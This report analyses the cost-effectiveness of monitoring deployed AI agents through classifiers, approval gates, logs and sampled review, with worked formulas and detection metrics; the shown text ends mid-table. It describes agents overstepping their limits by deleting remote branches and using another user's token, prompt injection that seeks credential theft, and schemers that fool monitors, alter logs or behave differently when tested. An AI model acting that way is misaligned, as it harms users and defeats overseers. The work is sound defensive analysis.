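# Cost-effectiveness of monitoring mechanisms for deployed AI agents

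## What is monitored when an AI agent works, and by what means?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a payment interface. Organisations use agents to write and deploy software, handle correspondence, manage files and sometimes move money. An agent can mistakenly delete a database or send a password to a stranger while its user is away, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it.

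Organisations that deploy AI agents monitor them mostly in four ways: automated checks on what the agent writes or is about to do, stored logs of what it did, human approval before an action, and human reading of a sample of finished work. All four take resources and miss some problems. A mechanism is cost-effective when the harm it prevents outweighs the money, time and interruption it requires. A monitor is any person or program that examines an agent's behaviour to flag or stop harmful actions, and what it can examine depends on how the agent runs.

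### The agent loop and the trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is an action for the harness to carry out, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user with no further call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

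The model only outputs text that describes an action, and the harness carries the action out. To prevent an action rather than discover it later, a check has to run after the model outputs the text and before the harness acts on it.

A session's trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. In Codex, a single step can add separate items for the model's reasoning, the tool's name and exact arguments, and the tool's output. The reasoning item contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Someone reading the trace can therefore see the agent's actions in full but only a summary of its reasoning.

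A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model's working prompt no longer matches the full history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also shortens long conversations. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a limit the user stated early on, such as "don't push", can disappear when this happens, and the automated check that relies on the conversation can no longer enforce it. Anyone who wants the complete trace has to store it separately.

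### One request, one deletion

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." In the version-control system git, a branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches exist only on a developer's machine, while remote ones sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of their names and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local ones.

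A blocking check finishes before the harness carries out an action, while an after-the-fact check runs once the action is done. Claude Code lets customers attach their own scripts, called "hooks", at either point. According to Anthropic's reference, a PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can block it, and a PostToolUse hook runs after a call has succeeded. A blocking check delays the agent while it runs, and a mistaken block interrupts legitimate work. An after-the-fact check need not delay the agent, but it runs too late to prevent a harmful action such as deleting branches.

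How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts payments, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a sealed-off test environment as reversible. Claude Code similarly skips the automated check for edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them later through version control, but it generally checks shell commands and web requests.

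### What the four mechanisms would have seen

An output check is an automated test of what the agent writes or is about to do. It can be a crude rule that refuses certain commands, or a second language model. Claude Code has both. Fixed rules decide some actions, and in auto mode a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead, judges most of the others that could do damage. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool results because hostile text tends to enter through them.

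In the branch case, the classifier would have received the words "clean up old branches", the command that listed the remote branches, and the delete command with its pattern, but not the list of branch names that the listing command returned. Anthropic expects the classifier to block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

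Such a check requires extra computation, because the classifier has to process a transcript for each call it judges, and it adds waiting time. Partnership on AI cautions that monitoring systems can add costs comparable to those of the agents themselves. Who pays is partly a commercial decision. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it was no longer charging subscribers on several of its plans for the classifier's overhead, which moved the expense to Anthropic without reducing it.

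An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person to allow an action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic says the prompt shows what the agent is about to do, followed by the user's options. Faced with the delete command, the user would have known which branches the request was about, information that wasn't available to any program. That helps only if the user reads the command and works out what the pattern matches, and people who click through prompts all day tend to stop reading them closely. A gate also takes up the approver's attention and leaves the agent idle while it waits. Few organisations count either as spending on monitoring, so they can underestimate what a gate costs.

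An action log is a stored record of the agent's actions, and it detects nothing until a person or program reads it. Claude Code keeps its session transcripts as files in the user's configuration directory. A full log of the branch session would have held the request, the listing with the branch names, the pattern and the deletion. If a colleague notices three days later that a branch is missing, the team can use the log to find out which session removed it and probably what else was removed, which helps them restore the work from another copy. Logs also preserve near misses, such as a deletion that the server refused, which leaves no damage for anyone to notice. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* includes near misses among the things that effective monitoring can reveal.

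All this assumes that the agent cannot edit its own record. In recent versions of Claude Code, the auto-mode classifier blocks writes to the session transcripts by default, though the agent can still read them. The deployer pays to store the records and to have someone read them when necessary.

In sampled review, people read a chosen fraction of finished sessions. The reviewer has the whole trace, isn't holding up an agent, and can compare the request with everything that followed, including what the agent told the user at the end. In the example of the branches, review would have come too late to stop anything, and it might not have happened at all. If an organisation reads one session in twenty (an assumed figure), there is a 95% chance that nobody reads this one. In return for the reviewers' wages, the organisation mostly learns how often agents overreach in this way and which rule would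 stop the next case.

A model can also do the reading. For the system card, the report published alongside Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a monitor built on an earlier model over roughly 10% of the actions Claude Opus 4.6 took in internal use, then analysed the flagged actions with the help of another model. Because a model rather than a person reads the sample, this is an automated check, run after the actions have been taken.

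### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, 10 of them are harmful, and a monitor flags 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 92 | 9,898 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, the usual measure of detection power, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, here 92 out of 9,990, or a little under 1%. (Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate.) The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, 0.1% in this example. Precision is the share of flags that point to a harmful action. Here it is 8%, so 92 of every 100 flags are false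 alarms.

Precision is this low, even though the monitor wrongly flags fewer than one harmless action in a hundred, because of the base rate. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor's precision would rise to about 47%. Precision measured on a test set with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids a common combined score because misuse is much rarer in practice than in a benchmark, and instead reports recall at a fixed limit on false alarms.

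The ceiling is needed because the two rates rise and fall together. Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold. If the deployer lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless work.

Figures measured per action are not interchangeable with figures measured per session. With a false-alarm rate of just under 1% per action, a session of 100 harmless actions would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

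The table does not show detection latency, which is the time from a harmful action until somebody or something can respond to it. A check that blocks the branch deletion leaves no such delay. With a log, the delay lasts until somebody notices that something is missing, and with sampled review, it lasts until the reviewer reaches that session.

Harm can also build up over many steps, which makes "when" harder to pin down. In one trace constructed by Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, logs in with the passwords it receives, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be a guess that interrupts innocent work, and a flag at message 71 would be too late. The researchers credit a monitor only if its first flag falls within the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first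 commitment to anything harmful until it executes the overall goal. A plain count like the one above would score the flag at message 71 as a full hit.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeager behaviour. The agent understood the goal and was trying to help, but went beyond what the user would have approved. Such actions are hard to catch because the trace shows ordinary problem-solving and no hostile reasoning. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card describes a worse case, in which an agent that needed to log in to GitHub, a code-hosting service, found an access token it knew belonged to another user and used it.

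An honest mistake can look much the same from outside. The agent misjudges what an action will affect, mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. The branch deletion may have been partly such a mistake. The distinction hardly matters for a blocking check, which has to stop the action either way, but it matters more to the people who have to prevent a recurrence.

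Another threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or email to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Claude Code's classifier isn't given tool results, so it can't detect the planted text directly, but it does check the actions the agent attempts next. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to post stored credentials to a web address, and the classifier can block the post without having read the file. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones before the agent reads them.

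Some of these defences fail when the user is the attacker. An approval gate offers no protection if the attacker is the one approving, and a check that treats the user's words as authorisation has the same weakness. The organisation then needs a monitor that reports to someone other than the user. Pramod and colleagues study users who split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. A check that examines one request at a time has little evidence of that goal, whereas one that examines the accumulated history at least covers the requests that make it up.

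The remaining source is a model that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described auto mode, it reported that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior. Unlike all the others, such an agent would have a reason to work against the monitor, by writing plausible excuses for its actions or altering its log. Hiding the agent's prose from the classifier keeps the excuses from influencing it, but the classifier will then miss a plan that is revealed only in the agent's reasoning while every action looks harmless.

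## What does it mean for a monitor to be cost-effective?

A monitor's net benefit, in dollars, is the loss it prevents minus the cost of using it. This depends on how often the agents cause harm, what that harm costs, and how much the organisation spends on checks and false alarms. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions can therefore be worth the money for one organisation but not for another.

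### From detection rates to dollars

Suppose agents make N tool calls a month and a share π of them, the base rate, is harmful. If a monitor has recall r, the chance that a randomly chosen call is both harmful and flagged is πr. Each harmful call costs L on average, but a flag saves only the avertable share, a, the fraction of the loss that somebody can still prevent when the flag arrives. This share is 1 for a blocking check and shrinks as detection gets later. The monitor therefore saves an average of πraL per call.

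Running the monitor costs c per call, whether or not the call is harmful, and each flag costs a further h to handle. Harmful calls produce flags at a rate of πr and harmless ones at a rate of (1 − π)f, where f is the false-alarm rate. Subtracting both costs and multiplying by the number of calls gives the monthly net benefit:

N × [πraL − c − (πr + (1 − π)f)h]

Harm that the monitor misses doesn't appear in the formula, because the organisation would suffer it with or without the monitor.

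Suppose a company is considering a blocking check for its agents. All the figures in the table are assumptions, and real deployments could differ greatly, particularly in recall, which is hard to measure.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Tool calls per month (N) | 1,000,000, in 10,000 sessions |
| Harmful calls per month | 50, each in a different session (π = 0.00005) |
| Loss from each harmful call (L) | $4,000 |
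| Recall (r) | 0.80 |
| Avertable share (a) | 1 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.004 |
| Cost per check (c) | $0.002 |
| Cost per flag (h) | $0.25 |

The check stops 40 of the 50 harmful calls, which saves $160,000. Running it on a million calls costs $2,000. It also raises about 4,040 flags, of which about 4,000 are false alarms, and handling all the flags costs about $1,010. The net benefit is therefore about $157,000 a month, and the company pays about $75 for each harmful call the check stops.

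Acting on the flags is worthwhile even though only 1% of them are correct. Each flag has a 1% chance of preventing a $4,000 loss, which is worth about $40, and acting on it costs $0.25. Whether precision is too low depends on the cost of acting on a flag and the size of the loss that a correct flag prevents.

### How rare can harm be before the check stops paying?

Few companies know their base rate, so it helps to turn the question round and ask how low it could go. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for π gives the break-even base rate:

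π* = (c + fh) / (raL − (r − f)h)

The numerator is the average cost of checking a harmless call. In the example, this is $0.002 for the check plus a 0.4% chance of a $0.25 false alarm, or $0.003. The denominator is roughly what the check saves when a call is harmful, about $3,200. The break-even rate is therefore about one harmful call in a million. The company only needs to be fairly sure that it has at least one harmful call a month, so it doesn't need to know whether the number is 20 or 80.

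The $0.25 figure is based on the agent receiving a refusal and trying something else, which takes a little computation and time. If a person has to handle each flag, $5 is more plausible (five minutes at $60 an hour). The cost of checking a harmless call then rises to $0.022, and the break-even rate rises to about one in 145,000, or seven harmful calls a month. At the assumed 50 harmful calls a month, the check still nets about $138,000, but stopping each harmful call now costs about $555.

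The cost of human handling also changes what the company should try to improve. False alarms account for $0.02 of that $0.022, so halving the false-alarm rate would save ten times as much as halving the price of the check.

### Costs that rarely reach the budget

The invoice for a monitor shows mostly c. The other costs turn up in somebody else's budget or in nobody's.

Waiting is one hidden cost. If the check adds one second to every call (an assumed figure), the agents wait a total of about 278 hours a month. The delay may cost almost nothing if they run overnight. If a developer who earns $60 an hour waits for them, the delay costs about $16,700, more than five times the visible cost of the check.

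The cost of wrongly blocked work is harder to estimate, because the agent may find another route in seconds or give up on the task. If one false alarm in twenty led an agent to abandon a task worth $50 (again assumed), the company would lose another $10,000 a month and would probably blame the agent rather than the check.

The company may not have enough staff time to review every flag. At five minutes each, 4,040 flags take about 337 hours, which is roughly two full-time jobs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that reviewers must do more than sort alerts. When an agent that takes on new clients for a bank triggers a compliance flag, the reviewer has to know enough about banking to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. They also warn, from experience in cybersecurity, that overloaded analysts routinely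 miss critical signals. Adding flags can therefore lower the combined recall of the monitor and its reviewers, because overloaded reviewers may dismiss correct flags.

Monitoring also creates new copies of whatever the agent handled, such as customers' messages, medical details or passwords, and gives more people and programs access to them. A company can include some of the resulting costs in c, such as the cost of removing personal data before storage. It should also add the expected loss from leaks of the monitoring records to the calculation.

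Building, testing and maintaining the check also costs money, however few calls it examines. In the example, an engineering cost of $5,000 a month would hardly matter. But a company with the same rates and only 10,000 calls a month would gain about $1,570 from the check before that cost, so it would lose money overall.

### Accurate monitors that lose money

A monitor can be good at its task and still fail this test. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that end a coding agent's run early when it looks likely to fail. The loss here is wasted computation rather than harm, so the researchers could calculate every term in dollars by replaying completed runs at list prices. Their break-even rule has the same logic as the formula above. The share of running costs that the monitor saves must exceed the sum of its own cost, as a share of the same total, and the share of successful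 runs it mistakenly stops.

On 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor at telling runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. Stopping runs based on its scores saved 16.0% of the running costs, but the monitoring cost 44.9% of them, so the cost per solved task rose by about a third. On 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more expensive benchmark, the same model was somewhat less accurate but lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%. About half the runs on Pro failed, compared with a quarter on Verified, and each run cost more, so correct stops were more frequent and saved more money.

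A cheap monitor with modest accuracy can be more cost-effective than an expensive one. With a different coding agent on the Verified tasks, the small models that Liang and colleagues trained cost $0.44 for all 425 runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a monitor, cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 that the runs would have cost without it.

A detector that catches every failure can also cost more than it saves if it raises too many false alarms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors on simulated robot arms, where an alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. A correct alarm saves the rest of a doomed attempt, but a false one throws away an attempt that would have succeeded and requires a reset. The paper calculated that even an ideal detector, which recognised every failure at once, would be cost-effective only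 if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0–3.3%. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening.

The limit depends heavily on how much a harmful call costs. In the example deployment, where a person handles flags at $5 each, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 3.2%, well above the assumed rate of 0.4%. If harmful calls cost $400 instead of $4,000, the limit would fall to about 0.3% and the check would lose money.

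### What intrusion detection worked out earlier

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Intrusion detectors watch a network or computer for signs of an attack, and researchers used to compare them by their ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila argued that the curve alone isn't enough to choose the best threshold, or even to tell whether a detector is worth having.

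Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, lay the problem out as a decision tree. The detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, the administrator either responds or doesn't, and there either is an intrusion or isn't. Only mistakes cost anything in the basic version: responding to nothing, or failing to respond to an intrusion. The ratio of the cost of an ignored intrusion to that of a needless response is C. Working backwards through the tree, the administrator picks the cheaper response to each report. In the notation used above, the expected cost per session, counted in needless responses, is

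min{C(1 − r)π, (1 − f)(1 − π)} + min{Crπ, f(1 − π)}

The first term covers sessions without an alarm, and the second covers sessions with one. Each "min" marks a choice, and sometimes the better choice is the opposite of what the detector suggests. Ulvila and Gaffney found that, if ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding needlessly, one detector is useful only when the share of sessions that are intrusions is between about one in 15 million and one in 140. Below that range, the administrator should ignore every alarm, and above it, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

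They also applied the method to a simulated air force network from a 1998 evaluation, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. The best setting there caught 72% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 0.015%, at an expected cost of 0.009 per session, compared with about 0.033 for never responding. At lower base rates, a stricter setting was better even though it caught fewer intrusions. In a later paper, *A Decision Analysis Method for Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2004) conclude more generally that a detector's value depends on the costs of wrong decisions and the hostility of its surroundings as well as on its ROC curve. They say this runs contrary to common advice.

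The basic tree leaves out the cost of running the detector, which matters more when every check is a call to a language model. In the example deployment, acting on flags is worthwhile down to a base rate of about one in 3.2 million, but paying for the check is worthwhile only down to about one in a million. Between those two rates, a company should act on flags from checks it has already paid for but should not buy more checks.

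The upper limit is also useful. If a person can judge any call correctly for $5, it is worth paying them to review even the calls that the example's check has passed as harmless once more than about one call in 160 is harmful. This is the economic case for an approval gate on a small class of dangerous actions, provided that the approver is that reliable.

### Pricing harm or counting it

All of this is cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on harm and subtracts costs from savings. Many people would hesitate to price a leaked medical record, let alone an injury. Cost-effectiveness analysis instead counts cases of harm and calculates the cost of preventing one more. Someone still has to decide how much preventing a case is worth, but that decision comes at the end, where everyone can see it.

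Health economists have long compared treatments by an incremental ratio, which is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it brings, compared with the alternatives. NICE, which evaluates treatments for England's National Health Service, requires this ratio and measures health in quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length of life with its quality. For monitors, the corresponding ratio is the extra cost of a mechanism divided by the extra harmful calls it stops, compared with what is already in place.

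Suppose the company in the example can choose one of four blocking checks. The small classifier is the check described earlier, and all the other figures are further assumptions.

| Check | Monthly cost | Harmful calls stopped | Average cost per call stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifier | $5,000 | 38 | $132 |
| Small classifier | $3,010 | 40 | $75 |
| Mid-sized classifier | $15,010 | 42 | $357 |
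| Large classifier | $28,010 | 45 | $622 |

The older classifier costs more than the small one and stops fewer harmful calls, so it isn't worth buying, however much a harmful call costs. Economists call such an option dominated, and *Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)* uses the term in the same sense for screening strategies.

The mid-sized classifier fails for a less obvious reason, called extended dominance. NCPE, the Irish centre that assesses the cost-effectiveness of medicines, defines this in its glossary as the case where an option has a higher incremental ratio than a more effective alternative. Compared with the small classifier, the mid-sized one stops 2 more harmful calls for an extra $12,000, or $6,000 each, while the large one stops 5 more for an extra $25,000, or $5,000 each. If the company sent a random 40% of calls to the large classifier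 and the rest to the small one, it would stop 42 harmful calls on average, the same number as the mid-sized classifier, for about $13,010, which is $2,000 less.

That leaves a choice between the small and the large classifier. The large one would stop 45 harmful calls a month, 5 more than the small one, and each of those 5 would cost $5,000 to stop. Each would otherwise cause a $4,000 loss, so upgrading would make the company about $5,000 a month worse off. The large classifier's average cost of $622 per harmful call stopped is misleading because it includes the 40 calls the small classifier would stop anyway.

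The order of purchase matters for the same reason. A mechanism that stops 40 harmful calls on its own may add only 2 if another mechanism already stops the other 38, so a ratio measured in isolation is a poor guide to the mechanism's value as an addition.

### Is there a general limit on spending?

Executives often ask for a rule of thumb, and the best known in security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, an attack on a body of information succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on protection, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends z. Writing D for the potential loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, the expected net benefit of spending z is

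[v − S(z, v)]D − z

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. In one example, a breach would cause a loss of $400,000 and is certain without any spending, and spending z dollars lowers its probability to 1/(1 + z/100,000). The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss. This halves the probability of a breach and so reduces the expected loss by $200,000.

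Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This result is sometimes quoted as a law, but it depends on those two families and on the assumptions that the firm has no fixed costs, faces a single threat whose likelihood it cannot change, and cares only about average outcomes. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held more generally. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) reported that Jan Willemson challenged the 37% figure at a 2006 workshop.

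Monitors violate the assumption about fixed costs in particular, because a company usually has to buy a whole classifier or hire a whole reviewer and can't buy recall in small increments. In the example, the expected loss without monitoring is $200,000 a month, so the 37% limit is about $74,000. If the only available monitor cost $100,000 a month and stopped 40 harmful calls, it would exceed that limit but still leave the company $60,000 better off.

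A more useful result from the model is that, for one of the two families, the firm should spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much for the reduction in risk. The same may hold for monitoring an agent whose harmful actions look just like its ordinary work. Even if it is the riskiest agent in the company, the company would probably do better to restrict what that agent can access than to spend money monitoring it.

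### Disasters, unknown rates and other people's losses

The net-benefit formula works well for losses that are frequent enough to count and small enough to absorb, but much less well for disasters. Suppose the company also faces a one-in-100-million chance per call of losing $50 million. That adds $500,000 to the expected monthly loss, two and a half times the $200,000 from ordinary losses. If the chance is one in 10 billion, it adds only $5,000.

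The company has no practical way to tell these two situations apart. Even at the higher rate, it would wait more than eight years on average for one such event. A year without a disaster is 12 million calls, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 4 million (by the standard statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials). The expected loss at that rate would be $12.5 million a month, so a year without a disaster is consistent with anything from a negligible risk to a ruinous one.

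Even when the rate is known, the formula treats a 1% chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $500,000, which a company with $10 million in assets shouldn't do. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because, above some size, a sensible decision maker would rather pay the average loss than take the gamble. Their 37% figure therefore doesn't apply to budgets for guarding against disasters.

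Ordinary base rates are also uncertain, though less so. A company can count only the harm it notices, so poor monitoring makes harm look rare and better monitoring look unnecessary. The rate can also change in response to the monitor, because an attacker who learns what the monitor misses will send more of it, which raises π and lowers r.

Whether a monitor is cost-effective also depends on whose losses are counted. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026. The users bore some of that risk but had no say in the monitoring budget. In the example, the large classifier costs $5,000 for each additional harmful call it stops. If each of those calls would cost the company $4,000 and its customers another $3,000, the upgrade is worth buying when both losses are counted, but a company that counts only its own will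 decline it. Disasters widen the gap between the company's losses and the total, because a firm with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million of a $50 million loss, and other people bear the rest.

NICE handles a similar problem by deciding in advance whose costs and benefits count, and by reporting effects on other public bodies separately. A company could likewise report outsiders' losses separately. That would at least show whether counting them changes whether a monitor is cost-effective, although the company may not act on the result unless liability or regulation gives it a reason to.

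### Deciding without exact numbers

A company can still calculate cost-effectiveness despite these problems. If people disagree about the price of a harm, it can repeat the calculation at more than one price. NICE, for instance, asks for results at two values of a quality-adjusted life year, £25,000 and £35,000. In the example, the small classifier is the better choice if a harmful call costs $4,000, and the large one is better at $7,000. The better choice changes at $5,000, so the people in charge only need to agree on whether the true loss is above or below that amount.

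The company can use a range for the base rate too. If it has 5 harmful calls a month instead of 50, the check with automatic handling still nets about $13,000, but the version in which a person reviews every flag loses about $6,000. The company can therefore buy the automatic version without knowing the exact base rate, but it should examine its incident records more closely before hiring reviewers.

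For disasters, a range can run from negligible to ruinous, as it did in the example, which is too wide to guide a decision. The usual alternative is to set a minimum recall for the worst kinds of action and buy the cheapest arrangement that achieves it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes how to choose agent monitors either by weighing the benefit of detection against the costs of false alarms and monitoring, or by fixing a limit and doing as well as possible within it. The paper's limit is on false alarms, but the same reasoning applies to a limit on missed harm.

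A fixed minimum still implies a price for harm, though it can hide it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, under mild conditions, capping how often a cheap model hands cases to an expensive one is equivalent to putting some price on each handover. Likewise, if the company in the example insists on 90% recall, it has to buy the large classifier, and it is acting as if a harmful call cost at least $5,000. That price may be too high for a mistaken payment, and it is almost certainly too low for an action that could destroy the company or injure somebody. The people who set the minimum should work out the implied price before they commit to the minimum.

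They should also set a separate minimum catch rate for each kind of harm. A check could stop 45 of 50 harmful calls, which meets a 90% minimum, and still miss the only five that could have deleted a production database.

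## How is detection power measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

A monitor's recall depends on how readily it raises a flag and on which harmful actions the testers tried. If a vendor advertised the 80% recall assumed in the example deployment, a buyer would learn very little without the false-alarm rate and a description of the test set. Anthropic has published miss rates from under 6% to 17% for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, and all of them could be correct because they come from different tests.

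### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its recall (vertical axis) against its false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. A monitor that scored actions at random would flag harmful and harmless ones equally often, so its curve would be a straight diagonal. The better the monitor, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner, where it flags every harmful action and no harmless ones.

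The same system can have very different error rates depending on how it is configured. Auto mode's classifier runs a fast filter and then a slower check on whatever the filter flags. In results that Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of real harmful actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. With the slower check added, the classifier missed 17% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. On a million ordinary calls, the filter alone would raise 85,000 false alarms, and the full classifier would raise 4,000. Neither configuration achieved both the 6.6% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate.

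Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which equals the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful action above a random harmless one. Most of that area lies at false-alarm rates that no company could live with. Suppose a company with a million calls a month can handle 1,000 false alarms, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, monitor A catches 30% of harmful calls and monitor B catches 60%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, A catches 95% and B catches 80%. A would probably have the larger area, but if 50 calls a month are harmful, the company would catch 30 of them with B and only 15 with A. (All these figures are assumptions.)

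Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. A tester runs the monitor on harmless actions, sets the threshold so that it flags only the permitted share of them, and then measures the share of harmful actions that score above that threshold. The harmless set has to be large. With 1,000 actions, a limit of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so one odd example can move the threshold a long way. The set also has to resemble the deployer's own work, because a threshold that causes few false alarms in web development may cause many in database administration, where deletions are routine.

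### Why accuracy and F1 mislead when harm is rare

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that a monitor gets right. In the example deployment, 50 of a million monthly calls are harmful, so a program that never flags anything is 99.995% accurate. The check that catches 40 of the 50 and raises about 4,000 false alarms is 99.6% accurate, yet it leaves the company about $157,000 a month better off.

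F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't count the harmless actions that the monitor correctly passes, so a monitor that never flags anything can't score well. But F1 depends on the base rate, because precision does. The example's check would have an F1 of about 0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, but about 0.02 in the deployment.

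F1 can also rank monitors in the wrong order. A more cautious monitor might flag only 20 calls a month, 10 of them harmful. Its F1 would be 0.29, compared with 0.02 for the other check, but at the same price per call it would leave the company only about $38,000 better off. F1 weights precision and recall equally, whereas in the example a missed harmful call costs $4,000 and a false alarm costs $0.25.

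Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, made the underlying argument about intrusion detectors in 1999. By Bayes' rule, with base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

When harm is rare, πr is tiny, and precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. In the example, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 1.0% to 1.2%, while halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.004%, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

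Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. This matters most when a person has to respond to each alarm and may learn to ignore them. An automatic refusal costs so little that the example's check pays for itself at 1% precision, so the false-alarm rate matters less there.

### Where the harmful examples come from

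Testers can measure the false-alarm rate fairly easily because ordinary work produces thousands of harmless actions. To measure recall, they need harmful actions, and real ones are scarce.

Many testers therefore write synthetic attacks, which are harmful traces constructed to test a monitor. Testers can produce as many as they like and know which traces are harmful, but the set contains only attacks they thought of. Measured recall may be too high if the attacks are cruder than real ones, or too low if the testers searched for the monitor's weak points.

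Recall on a fixed set of attacks is also a poor guide to how well a monitor catches an opponent who adapts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a monitor that looks for models exploiting flaws in their training tasks. The monitor reliably detected around 90% of known exploits, but about 40% of the tested exploits escaped under sustained adversarial pressure, a condition Anthropic considers unrealistically hard.

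Testing on real incidents avoids the problem of invented attacks, but there are few incidents to test on, and they are collected only if somebody noticed them. Recall measured on them is therefore probably too high, because the harm people notice tends to be harm a monitor can also recognise.

A tester can also seed known harmful cases into live work and count how many the monitor catches. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point to precedents in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners examine, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. This method tests the monitor under working conditions, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that it plausibly overstates detection, because human reviewers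 and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. With agents, the tester must also make sure the planted action can't do any damage.

### One classifier, several miss rates

Anthropic's published tests of auto mode's classifier include synthetic attacks, real incidents and something close to seeding. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the published counts using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

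| Test | Cases | Miss rate | 95% interval | Classifier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 9–30% | Built on Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% | Built on Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 |
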